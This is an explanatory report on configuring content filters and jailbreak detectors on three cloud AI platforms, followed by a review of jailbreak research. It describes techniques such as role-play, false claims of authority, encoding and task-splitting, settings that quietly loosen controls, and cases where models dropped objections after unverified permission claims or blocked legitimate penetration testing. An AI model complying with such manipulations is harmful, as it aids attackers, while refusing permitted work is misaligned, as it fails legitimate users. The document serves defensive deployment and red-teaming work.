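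The probe is harder to copy because it needs the model's activations, and a bank that rents a model receives only text. If the bank runs a downloadable model on its own machines, it can read the activations and train a probe on the same examples as its text classifier. It would need to train a new probe if it changed models, because a probe's weights fit only one model's activations. Without a probe, the bank can still average two text classifiers, but Anthropic's results suggest this would help less.

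The classifiers Anthropic runs on its own models don't replace the bank's checks. Anthropic puts fraud and scams outside the scope of the hacking classifiers, although other classifiers may cover some of them. It also says it doesn't try to stop users from getting Claude to reveal its system prompt.

The bank also has to decide when customers see the answer. It could hold a two-sentence reply until the classifier has finished, which would add little delay. For longer replies, it might show the text as the model writes it and stop if the classifier's score rises too high.

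Errors in the surrounding software can let harmful text through even when the classifier works. During the 2025 red teaming, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a software error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

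## How the controls are configured on three cloud platforms

A bank that uses its cloud provider's checks doesn't have to train a classifier, but it still has to configure the checks. On each of the three large platforms, a setting that looks sensible can leave a check doing nothing. Microsoft (in Foundry) and Amazon (in Bedrock Guardrails) call a set of checks a guardrail, and Google (in Model Armor) calls it a template. The platforms differ most in what is on by default and in which setting takes precedence when two conflict.

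Configuration details change quickly. Google Cloud, for example, published release notes for Model Armor on 33 days between January and late October 2026. Settings described here without a date are as of early December 2026.

### Microsoft Foundry

To create a guardrail in Foundry, an employee needs the Foundry Account Owner role or higher. The employee starts from a list of default controls and, for each one, picks a risk, the points at which to scan for it and the action to take. The employee then assigns the guardrail to models or agents (models set up to use tools), reviews it and names it. Microsoft recommends testing on a non-production model, because assigning a guardrail changes behaviour immediately. For agents, Microsoft also offers a guided version that selects the controls based on the employee's answers about the intended users, data and tools.

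A new model comes with a default guardrail, which the bank can replace but not edit. Microsoft sets it to block content of medium or high severity in the four harm categories, in prompts and replies, and to check prompts for attacks by the user. The document shield is off by default. If the bank switches it on, the bank's software must also mark which part of the prompt is a document.

The thresholds are easy to set the wrong way round. Low is the strictest setting because it flags everything of low severity and above, while High flags only the most severe content. Microsoft's current table describes this behavior but labels Low "least restrictive" and High "most restrictive". Microsoft's documentation for the older version of the portal labels them correctly. Microsoft's advice to "start restrictive" by beginning with higher severity thresholds has the same error, since these let the most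 through.

A bank that chose Low, thinking it was lenient, could block messages from the customers who most need help. Microsoft's example of low-severity self-harm content is a bereaved person asking for advice about thoughts of self-harm. The default threshold of Medium would let that message reach the assistant, which could suggest a helpline.

#### An agent's guardrail replaces the model's

In Foundry, an agent with no guardrail of its own inherits the one assigned to its model. If the agent has its own guardrail, it replaces the model's entirely. In Microsoft's example, the model's guardrail scans prompts and replies for violence at High, while the agent's guardrail scans them at Low and has no violence control for tools.

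| Point | Model's guardrail | Agent's guardrail | Result for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | High | Low | Scan at Low |
| Tool call | Not applicable | None | No scan |
| Tool response | Not applicable | None | No scan |
| Output | High | Low | Scan at Low |

The agent's filters are stricter than the model's on user input and on the answers users see, but the agent has no violence check on its tools. Suppose a customer asks a bank's agent to list recent payments, and one has a threat from an ex-partner in its reference field. Foundry would not scan the list for violence when the tool returned it. If the agent copied the threat into its answer, the output check could block the whole answer, and the customer would see none of the payments.

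Because an agent's own guardrail replaces the model's, it can also remove protection. If the model's guardrail checks for user attacks and the agent's doesn't, the agent loses that check. The bank therefore has to include every control it wants in the agent's guardrail.

Some controls still in preview work only on models. Foundry lets an employee add them to a guardrail and assign it to an agent, but they have no effect on the agent. They include spotlighting, which re-encodes documents, and groundedness, which checks whether a reply is supported by its source documents. Agent guardrails also cover only agents built in Microsoft's Foundry Agent Service, so an agent that the bank built elsewhere and registered in Foundry would need other protection.

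Microsoft estimates that scanning adds 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point scanned. An agent that makes five tool calls has 12 points to scan: the request, five calls, five tool responses and the reply. Scanning them all would add 0.6 to 1.2 seconds.

#### Logging, blocking and permission to loosen

On Foundry, the log-only action is called "annotate". Any customer can set a model's attack shields to annotate only, but doing the same for the four harm categories requires Microsoft's approval. The setting is not available for agents for any risk.

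A bank can approximate a log-only trial without approval, at least on a model, because Foundry reports a severity for each harm category even when it doesn't block the text. The bank could set the threshold to High, which blocks only the most severe content, and use the reported severities to count what the Medium and Low thresholds would have blocked.

An account owner can set the harm thresholds to Low, Medium or High, and can turn the attack shields off. Turning off the harm filters requires Microsoft's approval. Only "managed customers" can apply, and Microsoft is not currently accepting new ones.

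A programmer can name a guardrail in an individual request, and it overrides the one assigned to the model. This option could give fraud investigators looser settings, but a programmer could also use it to select the bank's most lenient guardrail for every customer. That is a less obvious way to loosen a control, and the bank should check for it when it reviews the application's code.

A central team can set minimum controls for a whole Azure subscription, the unit in which Microsoft groups and bills a customer's resources. Setting them requires the Owner or Resource Policy Contributor role, and the team can exempt particular models. Foundry then lists the model deployments that don't meet the minimum so that someone can fix them. This check covers model deployments, so it may miss an agent whose guardrail is looser than its model's.

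### Amazon Bedrock Guardrails

On AWS, the bank has to create a guardrail before any of these filters can run. An employee names it and writes the message that customers will see when it blocks something. The employee then sets a strength for each harm category, separately for prompts and replies, and another for the prompt attack filter. For each filter, the employee also chooses between blocking and "Detect (no action)", which AWS added on April 7, 2025, according to the *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*.

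The employee also chooses between two tiers, Classic and Standard, which AWS introduced on June 23, 2025. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* lists only English, French and Spanish for Classic, while Standard supports many more. A British bank with Polish-speaking customers would therefore need Standard. AWS describes Standard as more consistent and reliable against prompt attacks but gives no error rates for either tier.

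Only Standard detects prompt leakage, a feature AWS added on November 19, 2025. It also looks for harmful content in code, including in comments and variable names. It accepts definitions of denied topics up to 1,000 characters long, five times the Classic limit, which would give the bank room to explain how investment advice differs from a question about its savings rates.

A bank might stay on Classic because Standard may process text outside the AWS region the bank normally uses. The bank selects a profile that determines the possible regions, so it should check these against its rules on where customer data may go. AWS recommends moving less critical applications to Standard first.

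#### Central rules that add up

On AWS, an organisation can set a guardrail for all its accounts, a department can add one for its own account, and an application can add a third. AWS applies the union of the three to each model call, according to its *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026). If the organisation's guardrail blocks prompt attacks, a team that leaves that filter out of its own guardrail is still protected.

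This feature became generally available on April 3, 2026, and administrators control it from the organisation's management account. An older option, from March 18, 2025, is a permission rule requiring model calls to use a particular guardrail. Without one of these, a bank depends on every programmer remembering to include the guardrail. Anyone with permission to edit an application's guardrail can weaken it, even setting its strength to "none".

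#### Checks at each step of an agent's work

AWS added two options for agents in June 2026. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (AWS, 2026) describes the first, an API introduced on June 16 that lets software request individual checks at any step without creating a guardrail. The API returns numerical scores for severity and confidence, and it checks for jailbreaks, prompt injection and prompt leakage separately. A bank could block a customer's attempt to override its chatbot's instructions but only log a request to see them, which a guardrail's single prompt attack category does not allow.

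This option only returns detection scores, so the bank's software has to compare them with its own thresholds and decide what to do. Those thresholds are in the application's code, where a compliance officer may find them harder to inspect than a named guardrail's settings.

The second option screens an agent's tool use. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) describes how guardrails can screen what an agent sends through AWS's gateway to a tool, another agent or a model, as well as the results of authorised actions. AWS announced the feature on June 17, 2026, as part of the system that decides which actions an agent may take.

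### Google Model Armor

A bank using Model Armor turns on the service and then creates a template. The template has a confidence level for each of the four adjustable harm categories and another for the combined jailbreak and prompt injection filter. It also has settings for sensitive data and malicious links. The bank can set the template to "inspect only" or "inspect and block".

The bank's software can call Model Armor directly, whichever company supplies the model. If the bank uses Google's Gemini models through the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, that platform can make the calls instead. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, this easier route doesn't screen uploaded documents. It also can't mask a card number, so the bank can only block the whole message or let it through.

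The command that connects the two services starts them in inspect-only mode, so a bank that runs it and changes nothing else won't block anything. Google Cloud says this mode provides no useful information if Cloud Logging is off, because there is nowhere to read the findings.

Copying Google's sample settings can block too many legitimate messages. One sample sets all four harm categories to block at the "low and above" level, which Google warns against in its general guidance because of false positives. The sample shows programmers how to write the command, but a bank that used it unchanged would probably turn away many ordinary customers.

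#### Floors that a lower level can override

Google Cloud also has floor settings, which stop employees from creating a template less strict than the minimum set for an organisation, a folder of projects or a single project. At project level, floor settings can also screen calls to Gemini that don't name a template.

Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* states that a project's custom settings override any floor inherited from a higher level, and that a project can disable inherited floors altogether. If the bank's security team requires jailbreak detection at Medium across the organisation, an employee with the Floor Setting Admin role on the card team's project could still change that project's floor to High, which catches less, or remove it. The security team should therefore decide carefully who gets that role on each project.

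How two floors combine is less clear when they cover different filters. In Google's example, a folder requires the filter for malicious links and a project inside it requires jailbreak detection. Google says that templates in the project must include jailbreak detection, but doesn't say whether they must still include the link filter. A bank can avoid this uncertainty by listing every required filter in the project's own settings.

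Google checks a template against the floor when somebody creates or updates it. A lenient template that existed before the bank raised its floor may therefore stay in use until somebody edits it. Since October 21, 2026, the bank has also been able to use custom organisation policies to require particular filters, which helps when a team leaves one out. Like the floor, these policies apply only when somebody creates or updates a template.

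When a request to Gemini names a template, the template takes priority over the project's floor. The platform then ignores Gemini's built-in safety filters, and a request that specifies both a template and those filters returns an error. With a floor and no template, the floor's filters and Gemini's can both run, and the stricter result applies. Adding a template can therefore remove a check, so the bank should rerun its tests afterward.

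#### Versions and locations

Each template also uses a particular version of Google's filters. Version 3 became the "Stable" version in most regions on September 18, 2026, when version 4 became "Latest". Google has postponed its planned retirement of versions 1 and 2 in most regions from November 29 to December 17, 2026. A bank that fixed its template to version 2 has to move it to a newer version before then.

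Location can affect which filters are available. On July 8, 2026, Google added support for keeping data in the UK while Model Armor processes it, but with a limited set of features. Since August 27, customers have been able to configure a template to allow processing outside the UK, which gives them features that the region lacks. A British bank should confirm that jailbreak detection works under its chosen setting before it launches its assistant.

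Google also sells Gemini Enterprise, a workplace assistant for company staff. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise* divides the setup between a security administrator, who creates the policies, and a Gemini Enterprise administrator, who applies them. The integration covers Google's assistant and agents that employees make with the built-in designer. It does not screen custom agents built with other tools, so staff who see Model Armor switched on could wrongly assume that it covers those too.

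### Setting up a bank's assistant from start to finish

Suppose the bank protects its customer assistant with Model Armor. Customers can upload letters, so the bank's software calls the service directly instead of using the Agent Platform integration. Calling it directly also lets the bank decide what to do about each finding.

The bank creates two templates because Google recommends separate ones for prompts and replies. The input template checks mainly for attacks and harmful requests, and lets account numbers through because the assistant needs them. The output template checks for harmful content, malicious links and full card numbers. Google's basic data filter is designed mainly for the US and includes items such as Social Security numbers, so a British bank would need the advanced version.

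For a first deployment, Google recommends High for hate speech and harassment and Medium for jailbreak detection. The bank follows this advice and also starts the other two harm categories at High. It sets both templates to inspect only, turns on logging and limits who can read the logs, which may contain customers' messages.

Before the assistant goes live, staff assemble 600 test prompts. Four hundred are harmless, including awkward ones such as the message from the customer whose ex has threatened to break an arm. The other 200 should trigger a filter: 35 for each harm category and 60 attempts to change the assistant's rules. Staff write some prompts in the languages their customers use, and keep a separate set of replies to test the output template.

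The 400 harmless prompts can reveal an obviously bad setting, but they are too few to measure a low error rate. Even if the filters flagged none of them, the true false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 3/400, or 0.75%, which is the usual approximation for the upper limit at 95% confidence. At that rate, 10,000 messages a day would produce 75 false alarms. The bank therefore also needs a trial on real traffic.

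The assistant runs for two weeks in inspect-only mode and receives 140,000 messages. Staff check whether each flag was right. The invented results below show why the bank should adjust each category separately.

| Filter | Starting level | False alarms in two weeks | Test prompts missed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | High | 3 | 2 of 35 | Keep at High |
| Sexually explicit | High | 2 | 1 of 35 | Keep at High |
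| Harassment | High | 120 | 3 of 35 | Keep at High, but refer to staff |
| Dangerous content | High | 5 | 21 of 35 | Change to Medium |
| Jailbreak and injection | Medium | 170 | 6 of 60 | Keep at Medium |

Most of the harassment alarms come from customers quoting threats they have received. The filter is already at its least sensitive level, so changing the threshold cannot help. Exclusion rules might let through real threats that use the same words. The bank decides to pass these conversations to staff.

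The dangerous content filter has the opposite problem, missing 21 of the 35 test prompts about forged payslips and similar fraud. Google advises lowering the level cautiously, and only for the category that needs it. In a second trial at Medium, the filter misses 9 of the prompts, and the bank accepts the change even though false alarms rise from 5 to 40 in two weeks.

The jailbreak filter is the hardest to decide on. At Medium, it raises 170 false alarms, about 12 a day, and misses 6 of the 60 attacks. Switching to High cuts false alarms to 30 but raises missed attacks to 17. The bank keeps Medium because the assistant can look up accounts. To make false alarms less annoying, the bank writes a refusal that invites the customer to rephrase the question or contact staff.

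The bank then switches both templates to inspect and block. Its software starts acting on hate speech and sexually explicit content first, then on dangerous content and jailbreaks, and continues to refer harassment to staff. Introducing the changes a few at a time makes it easier to find the cause if complaints rise. Google also recommends giving users a way to report messages that the filter wrongly blocked. These reports can go into the test set for the next change.

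The same process works on AWS with the "Detect" action. On Foundry, the bank would need approval to run a full log-only trial of the harm categories. Without approval, it could use the High threshold and annotations for a model, or replay past messages on a test copy of an agent.

### When the filter service fails

A filter can time out or become unavailable while the model is still working. The application must then either let messages through unchecked (failing open) or block them until the filter recovers (failing closed).

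If Model Armor is unreachable, returns an internal error or isn't available in the region, Google's Agent Platform skips the check and continues. Gemini Enterprise instead blocks the interaction by default, although an administrator can choose to fail open, according to Google Cloud's *Enable Model Armor in Gemini Enterprise*. On the Agent Platform, a request still fails if it goes to a region that lacks the named template.

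A bank that calls a filter directly has to program its own software to handle cases where the filter fails or takes too long. API7's *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* describes the company's gateway, which sits between an application and a model. The gateway can use Microsoft's filters and by default blocks the message in either case. Deployers can change this setting separately for prompts and replies.

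The example allows three seconds for each call to the filter, but the gateway splits long texts into pieces of up to 10,000 characters and checks them one after another, with no limit on the total time. A 100,000-character contract needs at least ten calls, so the customer could wait nearly 30 seconds without any call timing out. The bank would need to set an overall limit or tell the customer that checking the document will take a while.

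Failing closed is safer for an assistant that can change an address or move money, but it makes the whole assistant unavailable whenever the filter is down. A bank could compromise by disabling the tools during a filter outage and showing only prepared answers to common questions. On Foundry, annotations normally accompany a reply, so the bank's software could also hold back any reply that arrives without them.

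### When the answer arrives in pieces

Many assistants show an answer while the model is still generating it. By default, Foundry and AWS hold back each piece until the filter has checked it, so the customer sees the text in small bursts, with a slight delay.

Both companies also offer an asynchronous mode, which shows the text immediately and checks it in the background. Microsoft guarantees in *Content streaming* that a warning will arrive within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. That is roughly 170 words, which is longer than many of a bank's answers, so a customer might read the entire reply before the warning arrived. The application would then have to remove text already on the screen.

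Microsoft recommends the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, such as the bank's assistant. It suggests the asynchronous mode for uses where speed matters more, such as internal development tools. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* adds that AWS cannot mask sensitive information in asynchronous mode. A bank that relied on masking to hide card numbers would lose that protection if it switched to asynchronous mode to make the assistant feel faster.

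Model Armor has been able to check streamed text since May 12, 2026, and the feature left preview on July 10. If the bank's software sends each piece of text to Model Armor itself, it can wait for the verdict before displaying that piece.

### The three platforms compared

The table shows the main settings as of early December 2026.

| | Microsoft Foundry | Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Google Model Armor |
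|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Harm filters at Medium; user attack shield on; document shield off | No guardrail until the deployer creates one | No template until the deployer creates one; Agent Platform integration starts in inspect-only mode |
| Harm categories | Severity threshold for each | Strength for each, with separate settings for prompts and replies | Confidence level for each |
| Jailbreak detection | Separate on/off control | Separate strength; individual attack checks since June 2026 | One confidence level shared with prompt injection |
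| Logging without blocking | Attack shields on models; harm filters only with approval; not available for agents | "Detect" action | "Inspect only", with Cloud Logging on |
| Who can loosen a control | Foundry Account Owner; Microsoft must approve turning harm filters off | Anyone allowed to edit the guardrail; central rules only through the management account | Model Armor Admin for templates; Floor Setting Admin for floors |
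| If settings conflict | Agent's guardrail replaces the model's; a request can override the model's | All applicable guardrails run | Request template overrides the floor; project floor overrides higher levels |
| Streamed replies | Held for checking by default; asynchronous mode available | Held for checking by default; asynchronous mode available, without masking | Checking in pieces, generally available since July 2026 |

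## How well the controls hold against determined users

A filter that stops 99% of attacks can still fail against one person, because that person can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

When *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1%, a user who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of at least one success. The chance that all 100 fail is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%.

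| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Tests of two recent models found similar rates. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, attacks seeking help with chemical weapons succeeded in 1.4% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. At those rates, the chance of at least one success in fifty independent attempts would be 51% for Astra and 95% for Neon. But a single success may produce only one harmful answer, which is much less useful to an attacker than a universal jailbreak.

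### Why real attempts differ from the formula

Resending the same text helps less than the formula suggests, because a classifier normally gives identical text an identical score. Changing the text after each refusal can help more, because the user can keep whatever seemed to work and alter the rest, so *p* rises from one attempt to the next.

Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compares single-message attacks with attacks over longer conversations on 15 models. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.74% of the time with one message and 24.68% over a conversation, about the rate expected from ten independent single-message attempts. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16%, equivalent to about five attempts. Three Amazon models resisted conversations better than single messages. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast, a setting the deployer controls, cut the success rate of attacks over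 a conversation by almost 45 percentage points. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

Success also depends heavily on who is trying. In contest data covering 26 models, Gray Swan counts 4,508 participants and 5.7 million messages, of which 2.8% broke a model. Only 1,179 participants (26%) broke anything, and they averaged 133 breaks each. If every message had the same 2.8% chance, someone who sent 100 would succeed at least once 94% of the time. Some of the unsuccessful participants probably gave up after a few messages, but their share is large enough to suggest that skill matters too. An average success rate can therefore understate the risk from the few skilled users.

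### FAR.AI's test of four frontier models

In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI tried to find universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The test covered the models and their developers' safeguards, but not the filters that a deployer such as a bank might add.

The researchers collected 67 techniques, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums. The techniques included role-play, false claims of authority, encoding and follow-up messages. They can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so the researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red teamer chose.

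They ran these 1,500 attacks against 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half the goals were technical requests with little or no legitimate use, whatever the user's stated purpose. The other half were less technical but openly harmful. Testing every attack on every goal would have cost too much, so the researchers narrowed the field in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

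1. They tried each attack on 8 goals and kept it if it worked on at least 4.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 different goals and kept those that worked on at least half.
3. They ran the remaining attacks on all 72 goals and called an attack a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of them.

An attack that passed in one domain was enough to count.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
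|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | At least about $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | At least about $14,200, if one exists |

Expertise made a large difference. About 1.8% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 46% of the expert's. Ten random attacks would have a 17% chance of including a universal jailbreak, while ten of the expert's would almost certainly include one. The expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses as random search, but used techniques that had worked well before and left out those that rarely help.

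Repeating a request without any attack rarely worked. The researchers sent each of the 360 goals ten times in plain form. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of them at least once, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none.

The two strongest models stopped these plain requests in different ways. Anthropic's service rejected all of them before Fable 5 produced any text. OpenAI's service did the same for most biological and cyber requests, but in the other three domains the model itself usually refused. Google's and xAI's services rejected at least 80% of biological requests and a far smaller share of the rest. Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for Google's or xAI's model, which is consistent with the filters outside the model having helped.

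Newer models aren't always harder to break. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none were for Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other four domains. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which are older than the two strongest models, also had none.

Other tests point to similar differences between developers, so an attacker whom one model refuses can try another. F5's *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap, Security Is Not* (2026), a security vendor's monthly ranking, placed Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last for security in August. In May, FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that low-skill attackers could get past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, 98–100% of the time. One public jailbreak written for the previous version still worked unchanged.

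### How FAR.AI estimates the cost

The averages of $58 and $278 are the total spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. They imply that the researchers spent about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A real attacker may need only one jailbreak and would stop after finding it. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the cost for someone who gives each attack a quick trial and then tests the promising ones thoroughly:

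cost = *c* × [*k* + *s*(*K* − *k*)] × *N* × *d*

*c* is the price of one attempt, *k* is the number of attempts in the quick trial, *K* is the number in the full test, and *s* is the share of attacks that pass the quick trial. *N* is the number of attacks the person expects to try before finding a universal jailbreak. The correction *d* is 1 if the successful attacks are all different and higher if many are near-copies, because ten versions of one idea are harder to find by chance than ten separate ideas.

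FAR.AI sets *k* at 8 and *K* at 103. With 103 attempts, an attack with a true success rate of 85% has an 80% chance of passing the full test, and one with a true success rate of exactly 75% has a 5% chance.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an attempt costs $0.05, 10% of attacks pass the quick trial, one attack in 50 is universal and *d* is 1.2. The person makes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per attack, so the search costs $0.05 × 17.5 × 50 × 1.2 = $52.50. Without the quick trial, it would cost $309.

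For Grok 4.5, this method gives costs between $102 and $206 in each of the four domains where random search succeeded. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it gives costs between $307 and $581. The choice of method can change which domain looks weakest. According to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the simple average for Grok 4.5 was only $24 in the cyber domain. But by this method, cyber was the most expensive of its four domains, at $206. The models ranked in the same order under every setting the researchers tried.

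The $14,200 figure comes from a different calculation because the attacks produced no jailbreaks to divide the cost by. If a set of attacks would produce three successes on average, there is about a 5% chance of seeing none. The researchers therefore divide the cost by three, which gives a lower limit on the cost per jailbreak at 95% confidence. The bank's trial with 400 harmless prompts used the same approximation.

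This limit depends mainly on how many attacks the researchers tried, so an equal limit doesn't mean that Claude Fable 5 is exactly as hard to break as GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok 4.5 also has a limit of $14,200 in biology. The limit applies only to random search with FAR.AI's toolkit. All the dollar figures are based on what providers charge for each attempt, and leave out the work of building the toolkit and the chance that a provider closes the attacker's account.

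### What FAR.AI's test could have missed

The researchers used GPT-5.4 mini to score each answer for compliance, relevance and the share of expected harmful details it contained. An answer had to pass all three checks to count as a successful attack. On 600 answers that people had also labelled, the model's verdict matched the human one 89% of the time. The model wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

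The test therefore probably undercounted universal jailbreaks. If the errors were spread evenly, an attack would have to work on about 98% of goals to score 75%. In biology, the judge missed a third of the successes, so even an attack that always worked would score only 67%. The errors can't have been spread that evenly, because ten attacks passed in biology for Grok 4.3. Still, the lack of biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence than it appears.

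The human reviewers found no successful attacks among 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The researchers therefore couldn't measure how often the judge misses successful attacks on models that are hard to break.

FAR.AI's other large omission is adaptive attacks, which use the target's responses to improve the next attempt. Running such a search for every model and goal would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks can be particularly effective against the strongest models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. Their result for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore good evidence of resistance to common attacks, but not to adaptive ones.

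Franco (2026) concluded a month earlier, in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 Models*, that even the best-tested models can still be reliably broken if automated attacks continue for long enough. The two results are compatible because a model can resist 1,500 fixed attacks and still fail against a search that adapts to its responses.

### Measuring resistance in hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has measured the effort needed to jailbreak a model in time rather than money. As of December 2025, its team had jailbroken every model it had tried. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk given that month, compared two models released six months apart. The team needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first and more than 7 hours for the second.

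Davies calls time a rough measure, and it depends on what the testers already know. The team broke the first model in 10 minutes using a public attack it had seen before, so it did little searching. The time also depends on the subject. Jailbreaking one model took about 5 hours for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful categories. Across the latest models from different providers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours.

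Davies attributes the progress mainly to investment in safeguards rather than to more capable models. In a public contest, models' scores on difficult science questions explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks, so a bank can't assume that a more capable model will resist attacks better.

The difference between subjects matters even more to the bank, because developers have concentrated on biological weapons and hacking, while the bank worries about forged payslips, share tips and invented fee refunds. Claude Fable 5's result in FAR.AI's test is therefore little help in judging how well it would follow the bank's own rules.

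Cost and time describe only the first discovery of a jailbreak. Once somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, other people can copy it with almost no effort until the developer fixes the weakness. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Frontier Model Forum has proposed a rating system that looks beyond the difficulty of discovery to the capabilities a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. On this scale, a cheap jailbreak that produces a rude poem should rank below an expensive one that gives reliable help with a weapon.

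### Tests of filters that a deployer can buy

There is far less evidence on how long a commercial filter withstands someone who keeps trying to bypass it. The early 2025 Palo Alto Networks test mentioned earlier gives separate figures for three unnamed cloud platforms, each on its strictest setting.

| Platform | Jailbreak prompts blocked at input | Harmless prompts blocked at input |
|---|---|---|
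| 1 | 65 of 123 (53%) | 1 of 1,000 (0.1%) |
| 2 | 112 of 123 (91%) | 6 of 1,000 (0.6%) |
| 3 | 114 of 123 (92%) | 131 of 1,000 (13.1%) |

Platform 3 caught two more attacks than Platform 2 but blocked 125 more harmless prompts. Of its 131 false alarms, 95 were maths questions. The strictest setting may therefore be a poor choice even for a deployer worried about attacks.

The prompts came from a public benchmark, and people had confirmed that each one worked on at least one model. The platforms' input filters let through between 9 and 58 of them, but the model behind the filters refused many of those. This left few harmful answers for the output filters, which blocked two on Platform 1, one on Platform 2 and none on Platform 3.

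A 92% block rate gives less protection against a user who keeps trying. Someone who tried ten different prompts picked at random from this set would have a better than even chance of getting at least one past Platform 3's input filter. In the bank's invented trial of Model Armor, the jailbreak filter missed 6 of 60 attacks. At that rate, a customer who tried seven independent attacks would have a 52% chance of getting at least one through.

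The platforms have changed their filters since March 2025, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. A bank that wants current figures could have a few testers attack its assistant for a fixed number of hours, and record the time to the first success and the number of attempts. The testers should see the same refusals as customers, because determined users learn from those refusals.

### What attackers typed in practice

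Laboratory tests use elaborate attacks, but real attackers may not need them. Cisco's research group Talos examined records that coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex leave on users' computers. Hackers had accidentally exposed these files, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* reports that most of the time, the attacker simply claimed to have permission and the model complied. Others described the work as a security competition or a bug bounty, and some split a harmful project into harmless-looking pieces across several sessions. The researchers found no sophisticated encoding or trickery.

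Models sometimes objected, but often too late or only briefly. One attacker wanted software for flooding websites with traffic and said it was for testing a home network. The model objected only after it had written the basic tool. Another attacker was sending bulk email to people who had apparently never signed up. The model called this close to phishing, then dropped its objection when the sender claimed, without proof, that the recipients were former users.

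Other refusals were firmer. One model asked for proof of authorisation before testing a company's systems, and another refused to run an exploit against a live website. But when a model refused to help one attacker, the attacker switched to an uncensored model, which completed the task.

A false claim of permission is hard for either control to catch. The user isn't telling the model to change its rules, so a jailbreak detector may find nothing. A real security tester could send the same sentence, and the model often can't check who is asking. Blocking all penetration testing, as Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 do, avoids the problem but causes the refusals that Bianco complains about.

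The logs can't show how often such claims work, because they come only from attackers careless enough to expose their files, and those a model refused immediately may have left little worth finding. Talos also had trouble distinguishing some attackers from legitimate testers. The logs are still reason enough for deployers to test plain, plausible lies alongside complicated jailbreaks.

### Whether a jailbroken model still gives useful answers

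Bypassing a safeguard is useful only if the model then gives a good answer. Earlier research gave defenders some hope because disguising a request can confuse the model as well as the filter, as it did with Claude Opus 4. In 2025, Nikolić and colleagues named the resulting loss of answer quality the "jailbreak tax" and found that it ranged from almost nothing to more than 90%, depending on the attack.

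*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, an Anthropic paper from May 2026, finds that jailbreaking reduces models' capabilities less as the models improve. The researchers tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of science questions. They phrased each question in ten ways and kept the most successful phrasing for each jailbreak, as a persistent attacker might.

The paper reports relative loss, the share of a model's original score that it loses when jailbroken, so a fall from 80% to 60% is a loss of 25%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1%, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it had the most time to reason. Even with a jailbreak, Opus 4.6 scored higher on every set of questions than Sonnet 4.5 did without one. An attacker might therefore get better answers from a jailbroken strong model than from a weaker model that never refuses.

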